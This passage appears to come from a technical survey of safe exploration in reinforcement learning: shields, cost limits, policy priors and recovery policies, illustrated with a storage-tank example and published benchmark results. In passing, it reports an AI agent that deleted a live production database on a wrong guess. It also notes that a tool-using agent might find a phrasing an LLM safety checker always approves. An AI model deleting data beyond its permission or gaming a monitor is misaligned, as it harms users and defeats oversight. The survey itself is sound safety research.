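Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and now also delays the deletion of backups. These delays work like the shelf that Shaik and Venkataraman fitted below the edge of their robot's table. Agents may make the same mistake as often as before, but people can now reverse it if they notice within two days. Railway already offered keys that work in only one environment, and a key limited to the test copy would have blocked the agent's request to delete the live database, whatever the agent had guessed.

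## Shields that block dangerous actions during exploration

A shield checks an agent's actions against a model of the world and blocks or replaces the ones that could lead to harm. The agent can still explore at random, but only among the actions the shield allows. Like the restricted access key that PocketOS could have used, a shield works no matter what the agent believes.

Computer scientists first proposed shields for conventional control systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn.

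### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The designers begin by writing the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its most common form adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and has an inlet valve that is either open or closed. Three of its rules are

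G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Under the first two rules, the tank must never run dry or overflow. Under the third, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds, which limits wear. A fourth rule applies the same limit when the valve opens.

These are all safety rules in the technical sense, because any breach shows up after a finite number of steps. "The agent eventually reaches its goal" is not a safety rule, because the agent might still reach its goal no matter how many steps it has taken. A program can turn any safety rule of this kind into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when a breach occurs.

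### Finding the states where safety is still possible

The designers also need a model of the world, but only of the part that matters for safety. For the hot-water tank, they need to know that an open valve lets in one to two litres a second and that users draw off at most one. They can leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is supposed to learn.

A program identifies the states from which the agent can follow the safety rule forever, whatever the world does within the limits of the model.

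| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C (slope) |
| D | E (goal) | F (trap) |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits the edge. On C, the slope may carry it down into F whichever direction it tries. The rule is G(not F), which means the agent must never enter F.

1. The program starts with every square except the trap: A, B, C, D and E.
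2. It removes any square where every action might take the agent outside this set. That removes C, because the agent might slide into F whichever way it tries to go.
3. It repeats the check on A, B, D and E. Each of them has at least one action that is sure to keep the agent in the set, so the program stops.
4. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in the final set. It blocks the move right from B and the move right from E, and allows the other 14 moves from these four squares.

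A simpler filter that blocked only moves into the trap would let the agent step from B to C, where no action is safe. By the same reasoning, the shield for the hot-water tank stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while nobody draws any off.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct. Every allowed action leads to a state that has another allowed action, so the agent never reaches the error state and never gets stuck. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the model, the action could lead to a breach no matter what the agent did afterwards.

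Neither proof depends on how the agent chooses its actions, so epsilon-greedy exploration is as safe as any other method when the shield is correct. The shielded environment is a Markov decision process with some actions removed, so algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy in such a process will find the best one the shield allows. A shielded agent never tests whether F hides a treasure, so the destruction theorem for asymptotically optimal agents does not apply to it.

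But the proofs hold only if the environment fits the model. If the hot-water tank's pipe let in three litres a second, more than the model allows, the tank could overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

One type of shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Another checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the grid, the first type would offer an agent on B only up, down and left. The second would let the agent choose "right" but carry out a safe move, such as "down", instead.

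Replacing an unsafe action after the agent chooses it works even with an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, the training program can punish it for the blocked action or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. In either case the shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still contain unsafe choices. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, add that correction works with any learning algorithm but can bias what the agent learns, while filtering needs an algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions.

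Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the hot-water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them it was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded robots broke no rules. Some also learned faster because they ranked several actions at each step and could learn from each one the shield rejected. A robot trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield did not reach the maximum reward.

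The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of its two surfacing rules and did not change the score. Shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy for the hot-water tank, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less, though these were small problems with accurate models.

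### Limits on the probability of harm

This kind of shield blocks every action that adds any chance of harm. It would keep the agent off the slope at C even if the slope carried the agent into the trap only once in a million crossings. In most real settings, nearly every useful action carries some risk, so designers often want to limit the probability of harm instead.

A common kind of shield judges each action separately. It compares the lowest risk the agent could achieve before the action with the lowest it could achieve afterward, and blocks the action if the increase is too large. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a shield guarantees nothing about the total risk.

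In one of their examples, an agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take a risky action with a 10% chance of disaster or a safe action with no risk. At the third, it faces an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. Its total risk is 10% if it takes neither risky action, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. Suppose the limit is 20%. At each of the first two points, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that evaluates each step separately must treat them the same way. It either allows both risky actions, which exceeds the limit, or blocks both, even though one would have been acceptable.

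A shield that records the risks already taken can solve this problem, but not every problem of this kind. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a lever that causes disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would pull the lever in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would pull it in both is certain to cause disaster. When the agent reaches for the lever in one room, the shield has no evidence of what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows both levers is therefore unsafe, and a shield that blocks either one interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

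Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield that both guarantees safety and allows every safe policy. A shield can always do both only when the limit is zero.

They therefore build shields that guarantee safety while allowing as much as possible. In the two rooms, such a shield might permit the first lever and always block the second. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the choices the agent has tried to make and adds each one to the permitted set if the worst-case total stays within the limit. A newly permitted choice takes effect only in the next episode. If it took effect at once, the shield would approve the lever in whichever room the agent entered, and disaster would be certain.

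The table shows some results for agents that ignored safety and pursued only reward. In each cell, the first figure is the probability of disaster and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Blocks all avoidable risk | Judges each step | Adds choices between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
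| Battery management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The step-by-step shield blocked nearly all actions in the corridor and almost none in battery management. In the drone task, it was safer and more permissive than the new shield, but nothing guaranteed that result. All of these shields need the exact probabilities of every relevant event.

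### The storage tank behind an imperfect shield

In the storage-tank example, nobody knows which of the 1,000 valve settings would burst the tank, so the designers need a model to identify it, perhaps from the strength of the walls and the pressure at each setting. If the model only narrows it down to 50 settings, the shield has to block all 50. The controller then loses 5% of its options but cannot burst the tank.

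Now suppose the shield has a 1% chance of wrongly allowing the fatal setting. It then cuts the epsilon-greedy controller's yearly risk from about 9.5% to about 0.1%. It also cuts the worst-case risk of the quantilizer with q = 0.1 from 9.5% to about 0.1% if it errs independently on each decision, with a 1% chance each time.

Over a longer period, the risk depends on what kind of error the 1% describes. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong about the fatal setting from the start, then 99 plants in 100 are safe forever and the other one faces the full 9.5% risk each year. Averaged over all the plants, the risk of a burst is about 1% over a century and never goes higher. If the shield instead makes fresh errors, perhaps because of a noisy pressure sensor, the epsilon-greedy controller's risk is about 9.5% over a century, and a burst is certain eventually.

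The 0.1% figure also holds only if the best-looking setting is safe. If the proxy reward ranks the fatal setting first, the controller tries to use it in 99% of its decisions. If the shield makes fresh errors in 1% of decisions, the tank then lasts about four days on average. If the shield has a fixed flaw instead, one tank in 100 bursts almost immediately. A shield therefore protects much better against occasional random actions than against an agent that keeps trying the same dangerous action.

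### Robust shields built from samples

Designers who do not know the probabilities can estimate them from data, but if they treat the estimates as exact, the shield may permit actions that are too risky. If an action causes no harm in 100 trials, for example, its estimated risk is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals and allows only policies that stay within the limit even then. The agent is safe during and after learning if all the intervals contain the true values, which holds with 95% confidence in their experiments.

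The shield also gives the agent a risk budget. Before each step, the agent declares how much risk it would take in each state it might reach next, and the average must not exceed the budget it has left. This avoids the problem of the two rooms because, before the coin toss, the agent can assign its whole budget to the first room and none to the second. The shield can then determine which lever to permit without predicting what the agent would have done in the other room.

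The method assumes that designers can sample every action in every state, normally in a simulator. They must also know which events are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible event can have, because no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Where a robust shield existed, it kept to the limit, and its rewards approached those of a shield with perfect information as the samples increased. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often earned higher rewards, but they frequently broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The proof is better evidence of safety than the test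 results, because each safety check used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 46% chance of getting through 15 episodes without a failure.

### A shield that has to explore

A real tank has no simulator that is known to be accurate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must collect its own data while it works. The method assumes designers know which states can follow each action, but not how often. The agent's experience narrows the estimated ranges for these probabilities, and the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield aims to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action meets that standard, it allows the safest action and any others whose risk is within one percentage point of that action's.

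At first, such a shield rates nearly every action as dangerous. It blocks unfamiliar actions along with those that have proved harmful, so the agent never gets the data that would show which unfamiliar ones are safe. The shield becomes entrenched, just as a policy can. In an aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route that the agent had tried early on, because it rated routes with less data as riskier.

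Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent bypass the shield in 5% of its decisions, when it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random picks to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. One alternative is an optimistic shield, which allows an action if the lower end of its risk interval is acceptable. With a limit of 20%, the cautious shield would block an action with a risk between 10% and 30%, while the optimistic one would allow it.

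The table gives the results of the cautious shield after training, averaged over 100 runs.

| Environment | What the agent must avoid | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Getting too close to another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Slipping on the more rewarding road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
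| Gravity | Crashing into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent earned 9.57 in Crossroads and 30.35 in Gravity, but 40.1% and 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 in Gravity and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. In Crossroads, a shield that looked ahead only 75 steps let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe.

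Bypassing the shield is tolerable in these simulations because the agent starts again after an accident. The storage tank would lose most of its protection if its controller bypassed the shield. If the controller chose at random from all 1,000 settings in 1% of its decisions, the yearly risk would return to 9.5%, however good the shield was for the remaining decisions. At the 5% rate used in the experiments, the risk would be about 39%.

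### RECREG and its backup policy

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies together, one to earn reward and a backup to avoid harm. The shield allows an action if the backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the risk below the limit for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. Earlier methods also used learned recovery policies, but *RECREG* adds proofs of safety.

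The allowances for all steps must add up to no more than the overall limit. For example, an endless run with a 5% limit could allow about 3.0% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and 0.34% at the third, with later allowances shrinking fast enough to keep the total at 5%. The proof also requires that the backup policy can stay within the overall limit from the start.

RECREG has three modes. If the designers know the probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first episode. If they don't, RECREG either estimates the probabilities or learns the risk of each action directly.

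The guarantee for estimated probabilities requires the agent to try every action in every state many times. For a world with 100 states, four actions, a look-ahead of ten steps and an allowed error of 1%, the formula gives roughly 900 million tries of each action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. An agent that falls into a trap cannot go back to complete them. When RECREG learns risks directly, the guarantee holds only after learning has converged. Neither mode can therefore guarantee the safety of an agent that starts without knowing the risks and cannot restart after a fatal mistake.

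In experiments with known probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that also divides a risk budget among possible next states.

| Environment | Limit on violations | RECREG reward | RECREG violations | ProbShield reward | ProbShield violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −21.4 | 4.9% | −26.0 | 1.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.93 | 2.2% |
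| Grid with bombs | 1% | 26.3 | 0.3% | 19.0 | 1.5% |
| Small Pacman | 1% | 0.995 | 0.3% | 0.966 | 0.7% |

RECREG earned higher rewards than ProbShield in all four. Each method exceeded the limit once, by an amount that could be measurement error. Goodall and Belardinelli say ProbShield earned less because its agent can divide up the budget in many ways, which makes the best policy harder to find.

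The versions of RECREG that had to learn about risk also met the limits in almost all cases, with most exceptions in the larger environments. But these figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out the early violations that would matter most for a tank. Methods that limit expected cost were less reliable in the same tests.

### Shields for language-model agents

Several projects have built shields for language-model agents that call tools, for example to delete a file or send a payment. *ShieldAgent* (2025) first determines whether each condition in a safety rule is true, for example by searching the agent's past actions or using a content-moderation service. It then formally checks the rule. *MENTOR* (2026) turns a written manual of procedures into rules about the order of tool calls and the values they may contain. It blocks calls that break the rules and advises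 the agent on how to continue.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the designers assume about the environment from what the agent must guarantee. It points out that some commercial-style filters only match patterns, such as one call followed by another, without checking whether their rules conflict. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to tool calls from two security benchmarks. The study was offline, so it did not test whether a shield can stop a live agent in time.

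None of this provides a model of what an arbitrary command will do, so only parts of the original proof still apply. Designers can still write a rule such as "at every step, if the agent deletes a volume, a person has already approved that deletion", and a program can turn the rule into an automaton and use it to track the agent's calls. If every deletion has to pass through the shield and the record of approvals is accurate, the agent cannot delete a volume without approval.

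A shield usually cannot calculate which states are still safe. It can plan ahead through the steps listed in a manual, but not through the unknown effects of a command. It would have allowed the text search that crashed a kernel at DeepSeek, because nobody had thought to write a rule against searching. Without a model, there is also no proof that the shield blocks as little as possible, or that the agent will always have a safe action left. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that edits files, but it may be dangerous for one halfway through releasing pressure from a tank.

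The guarantee also depends on the shield correctly judging whether a rule applies. A rule against deleting live data would have protected PocketOS only if the shield had identified the volume as live. A shield that relied on the agent's description would have repeated the agent's wrong guess. A rule requiring approval for every deletion would not have depended on that judgment, but it would also have interrupted harmless deletions.

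If a language model checks the conditions and wrongly approves even 1% of harmful calls, the chance of harm grows with repeated attempts. The agent may also find one phrasing that the model approves every time.

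## Exploration under a cost limit

An agent under a cost limit can start without the model of the world or written rule that a shield needs to block anything. The agent receives a second score, called the cost, whenever something harmful happens, and learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a cap.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost C at each step and a limit d to the ordinary kind. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

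E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

among all policies for which

E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over random outcomes. Many experiments drop the discount factor and add up the costs in an episode. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step when it touches an obstacle, a limit d of 25 allows it to touch obstacles on up to 25 steps per episode on average.

A cost limit can make random choice the best policy even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that earns 10 at a cost of 1 or a slow route that earns 4 at no cost, and its average cost per trip must not exceed 0.3. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow one earns only 4. If the robot takes the fast route at random on 30% of trips, it stays within the limit and earns 5.8 on average.

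Instead of setting a limit on harm, designers could subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody knows the right size of the penalty before training. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit is easier to choose because it is the amount of harm the designers consider acceptable.

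Critics reply that designers can get a cost function wrong, just as they can get a reward function wrong. Ray and his co-authors answer that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, and that the same cost may apply to different tasks, since a robot should not hit people whatever it is building. This helps only with harms people can recognize and score, so it would not have helped at Alibaba, where nobody would have thought to put a cost on mining cryptocurrency.

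They also reject reversibility as a general test of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a surgical robot removing a tumour, along with bad ones. A cost function can penalize harmful actions without penalizing good irreversible ones.

### A price on harm

The most common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which applies a penalty λ to each unit of cost and adjusts λ during training.

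1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the training program records the average reward and cost.
2. The program adjusts the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
3. It replaces λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The number η sets how fast the price moves.
4. The agent runs another batch with the new policy.

The penalty weight λ therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. If λ starts at zero, the agent at first learns with no penalty for harm.

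The penalty weight can also overshoot. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01 and the untrained agent has an average cost of 125. The weight then rises by 1 per batch. Once the agent causes no harm, the weight falls by only 0.25 per batch, so undoing one early rise takes four batches. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) explains that this can leave an agent too cautious for a long time. The paper's remedy is a small η while the agent is over the limit and one roughly ten times as large once it is under.

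*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) presents a different method, CPO, which tries to respect the limit at every update. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it, the program uses only data from the current policy to estimate how nearby policies would perform. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the current policy is small. The divergence must be small because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

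The KL limit here restricts how far each update can move the agent from its latest policy, but it doesn't cap the total change over many updates. The KL limit used to train language models instead measures distance from a fixed base model.

CPO bounds how far a single update can exceed the cost limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the update will stay within it. A version with stronger guarantees is possible in theory, but its steps would be too small to be practical. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced a related method called FOCOPS, notes that errors in CPO's estimates force it to take extra steps to get back under the limit, and that these steps do not always work well.

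### From Safety Gym to CRAX

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. The announcement describes the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

In Safety Gym, one of three robots must reach a place, press a button or push a box. Its surroundings contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects, and the layout changes each episode. Ray and colleagues measured the trained policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure matters most for exploration because it includes the harm the agent did while learning.

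The methods were tested on 18 tasks. The table gives their results as a share of the results from PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the limit, but over all of training they still did about a quarter as much harm per step as agents trained without it. The limit allowed some of that harm. They also earned three quarters less reward. CPO, which was designed to respect the limit throughout training, did worse on both measures of cost.

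*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows that the trade-off remains. It tested seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A trained policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. In the table, a win means the highest reward among the safe methods on one of the 24 combinations of task and level.

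| Method | Share of combinations where it was safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |

The fixed penalty was safe on 88% of tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest, which supports the argument that designers cannot choose one penalty in advance. The Lagrangian method was the most reliable but rarely earned the most reward. Rankings also depend on tuning. On one task, changing one setting unrelated to safety raised the Lagrangian agent's reward above that of FOCOPS.

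Camera images made the problem much harder. On five of the eight tasks no tested method learned anything useful from them, even when it could ignore the costs.

Each agent trained for 500 million steps. The tank controller would need 50,000 years to make that many decisions, so these results show what is possible in a fast simulator, where harmful actions do no real damage.

### Averages and rare disasters

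An agent that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 2,000 in each of the others has an average cost of 20, so CRAX would class it as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli say that cost limits are often unsuitable where safety is critical, because a limit on the average does not rule out the worst events.

Suppose the tank's designers give a burst a cost of 1 and set a limit of 0.01 expected bursts a year, which is one in a million per decision, the same risk as with the human operators. A company with 100 plants operating exactly at this limit should expect about one burst a year. The epsilon-greedy controller would meet the limit at ε = 0.001 if its best-looking setting is safe, but it would then try only about 1% of the settings a year.

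Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.9999, a burst one year from now counts 37% as much as a burst today, and one ten years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much. A controller could meet a discounted limit while making a distant burst almost certain.

One alternative is to limit a quantile of the cost. Li and colleagues require that

Pr(total cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of episodes that may exceed the limit. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes must stay within it. The training program sorts the episode costs in each batch, reads off the value that 95% of them do not exceed, and smooths it over successive batches. It then adjusts the price using this value instead of the average. On simulated tasks from Safety Gym, their method met its quantile limits and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with.

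A limit on the 95% quantile of cost can miss a dangerous policy if the danger is rare enough. Suppose the limit, d, is 25. A policy with a cost of 200 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest has an average cost of 20, which passes, but its 95% quantile is 200, which fails. A policy with a cost of 2,000 in 1% of episodes also averages 20, but its 95% quantile is zero, so it passes both tests. It would fail a limit on the average of the worst 5% of episodes, which is 400.

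A quantile limit adds nothing for the tank. A tank can burst only once, so the expected number of bursts in a year equals the probability of a burst. Requiring no burst in 99% of years is therefore the same as the original limit of 0.01. Requiring no burst in 95% of years would be looser, allowing five bursts a year across 100 plants.

### Harm the agent must cause before it can learn

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many methods significantly violate their safety limits during training, especially when they try new states or actions. This can happen with the Lagrangian method because its multiplier depends on the cost measured so far. The tank's measured cost is zero until it bursts, so a multiplier that starts at zero is still zero when the controller first tries the fatal setting. The multiplier rises only after the tank has burst.

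A long record without accidents is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per decision is below 1 in 100,000, the controller must make about 300,000 decisions without a burst, since 0.99999^300,000 is about 0.05. That takes 30 years at one plant, and it shows only that the yearly risk is below about 0.095, far above the limit of 0.01. Showing that the risk per decision is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes ten times as long.

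The test itself is dangerous. Even if the true risk is one in a million per decision, the tank has a 26% chance of bursting during the 300,000 decisions. The result also applies only to the policy used during the test. If the controller keeps learning, its next policy may choose the fatal setting far more often.

A company with 100 identical plants could collect 300,000 decisions in under four months. If the plants shared their data, one burst would warn the other 99. Sharing would reduce the number of bursts but not prevent the first one, and it fails if the tanks have different weak points.

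Designers can also attach the cost to an early warning, such as high pressure or strain in the tank wall. Warnings are much more frequent than bursts, so the agent can learn from them without destroying anything. How well this works depends on how reliably the warning precedes a burst. If the cost is attached to high pressure, a setting that bursts the tank without raising the pressure first would carry no cost.

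### Policy priors

An agent that starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe does not have to discover every danger for itself. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from such a policy, called the policy prior. The prior may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it can perform poorly as long as it keeps within the cost limit.

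SOOPER also learns a model of the world, which in practice is a group of neural networks. When the networks' predictions differ, it treats the outcome as uncertain.

1. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and the prior then takes over. Uncertainty raises the forecast.
2. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior acts.
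3. After the episode, SOOPER updates its model with the new data.
4. It trains a new policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have to step in, and the agent gets a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would go on to earn. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations.

For example, suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10. The agent may take an action with a forecast of 12, but the prior takes over if the forecast is 18.

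The bonus makes this directed exploration. As the agent learns about unfamiliar situations, the forecasts become less pessimistic and the range of permitted actions grows. A policy trained this way may act recklessly inside the model, where its actions harm nobody.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every episode. They also prove that its average shortfall per episode against the best policy that meets the limit shrinks to zero. Both proofs require a safe prior and a model whose margins of error contain the truth. The world must also change smoothly with the agent's actions, within bounds that the designers know, and random disturbances must follow a bell curve.

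In simulation, the researchers trained priors under altered physics and then let SOOPER continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that did so. It also worked with camera images as input on a pole swing-up task, and with a prior trained only on recorded data.

The researchers then ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simple physics simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because delays and measurement errors affected the car. But the car returned to a starting position after each attempt, and the researchers describe learning without resets as an open problem.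 The limit still applies to the expected cost, so it permits rare disasters.

In the tank example, safe exploration depends heavily on the prior and on smoothness. If the operators' habits serve as the prior, their risk already reaches the limit of 0.01 bursts a year, so the controller cannot explore. Raising the limit to 0.02 would allow some exploration but could add up to one expected burst a year across 100 plants. The controller could work outwards from familiar valve settings if neighbouring settings have similar effects. But if the settings near the fatal one show no sign of danger, the smoothness assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

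### Recovery policies

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies during training. The main policy learns the task, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the robot gets too far from a normal upright position, as measured by the height and tilt of its body. The permitted region starts small and grows during training. The designers set its boundary by hand, whereas *RECREG* switches to its backup policy based on an action's estimated risk.

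If the training program treats the recovery policy's actions after a handover as the main policy's own, it will misidentify which of the main policy's choices led to high reward. SafeExplorer therefore leaves those steps out of that calculation. It separately trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded.

The researchers tested it on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs; Ant, a four-legged robot; and a model of the Go1 robot dog. The table gives the average number of falls over a full training run and the standard deviation across ten runs. CPO and the Lagrangian method had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode.

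| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| CPO | 17 ± 24 | 838 ± 152 | 37,364 ± 4,787 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 9 ± 16 | 3,586 ± 2,515 | 12,859 ± 1,649 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 ± 15 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

SafeExplorer earned more reward than both cost-limit methods on every robot. The cost limits worked on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy. On Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times its limit, and fell more often during training than PPO, which had no limit.

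But the table leaves out the falls needed to train the recovery policies: 168 on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. Including them shrinks SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO from a factor of 43 to 2 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. SafeExplorer's total on Ant is about 22 times CPO's. Engineers could train the recovery policy in a simulator or a padded rig and reuse it for many tasks, which would mean fewer training falls per task.

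A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and stopped the robot from learning its task. Before relying on a recovery policy, Daneshmand and colleagues advise testing it in states where the robot would otherwise be certain to fall.

To measure the effect of randomness, they also trained SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah with normally distributed noise added to every action. The first column shows the standard deviation of the noise.

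| Noise | Falls (mean ± standard deviation) | Reward (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 ± 1,062 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 ± 587 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 ± 981 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 ± 542 |

Even without noise, there were more falls here than in the main results because the permitted region was wider. A noise level of 0.05 made no clear difference. At 0.10 the average number of falls was more than double the figure without noise, and at 0.20 it was ten times that figure. Falls varied so much between runs that the increase at 0.10 could partly be chance, but the loss of reward at that level is much clearer.

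In the test, extra randomness did harm without increasing reward. The main policy already chose its actions partly at random in the runs without added noise, so the test does not show that exploration itself is harmful. The noise also disturbed the recovery policy, which normally acts without randomness. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's corrections. Repeating the test with noise in the main policy alone would show how much of the damage came from riskier exploration and how much from weaker recovery.

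A recovery policy also needs time to act. It may have time to catch a robot that tilts before falling, but not to save a tank that bursts the moment the valve reaches the fatal setting. If pressure instead built over several minutes, a recovery policy could release it. HalfCheetah's recovery policy failed in 0.21% of its interventions and Ant's in 8.7%. At those rates, the epsilon-greedy controller's yearly risk would fall from 9.5% to about 0.02% or 0.9%. As with an imperfect shield, the protection would be much weaker if the fatal setting had the highest proxy reward. The tank would then last about two and a half weeks on average, even at the lower failure rate.

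## Exploration guided by a mentor

A recovery policy takes over once the agent is in difficulty. An agent can also give up control earlier, by asking a mentor to choose the action as soon as it meets something unfamiliar. The mentor only needs to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognize every danger.

This makes a mentor useful where a supervisor with a veto would fail. Cohen and colleagues accept that blocking dangerous actions is the better method if a mentor can spot them as they arise, because it leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour alone. But they expect that in complex environments, people avoid some dangers only because the actions that lead to them are complicated and unfamiliar. The tank's operators, for example, would have no reason to veto the fatal setting if a controller proposed it, but they would almost never pick it if the controller asked them to choose.

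### Asking when there is something to learn

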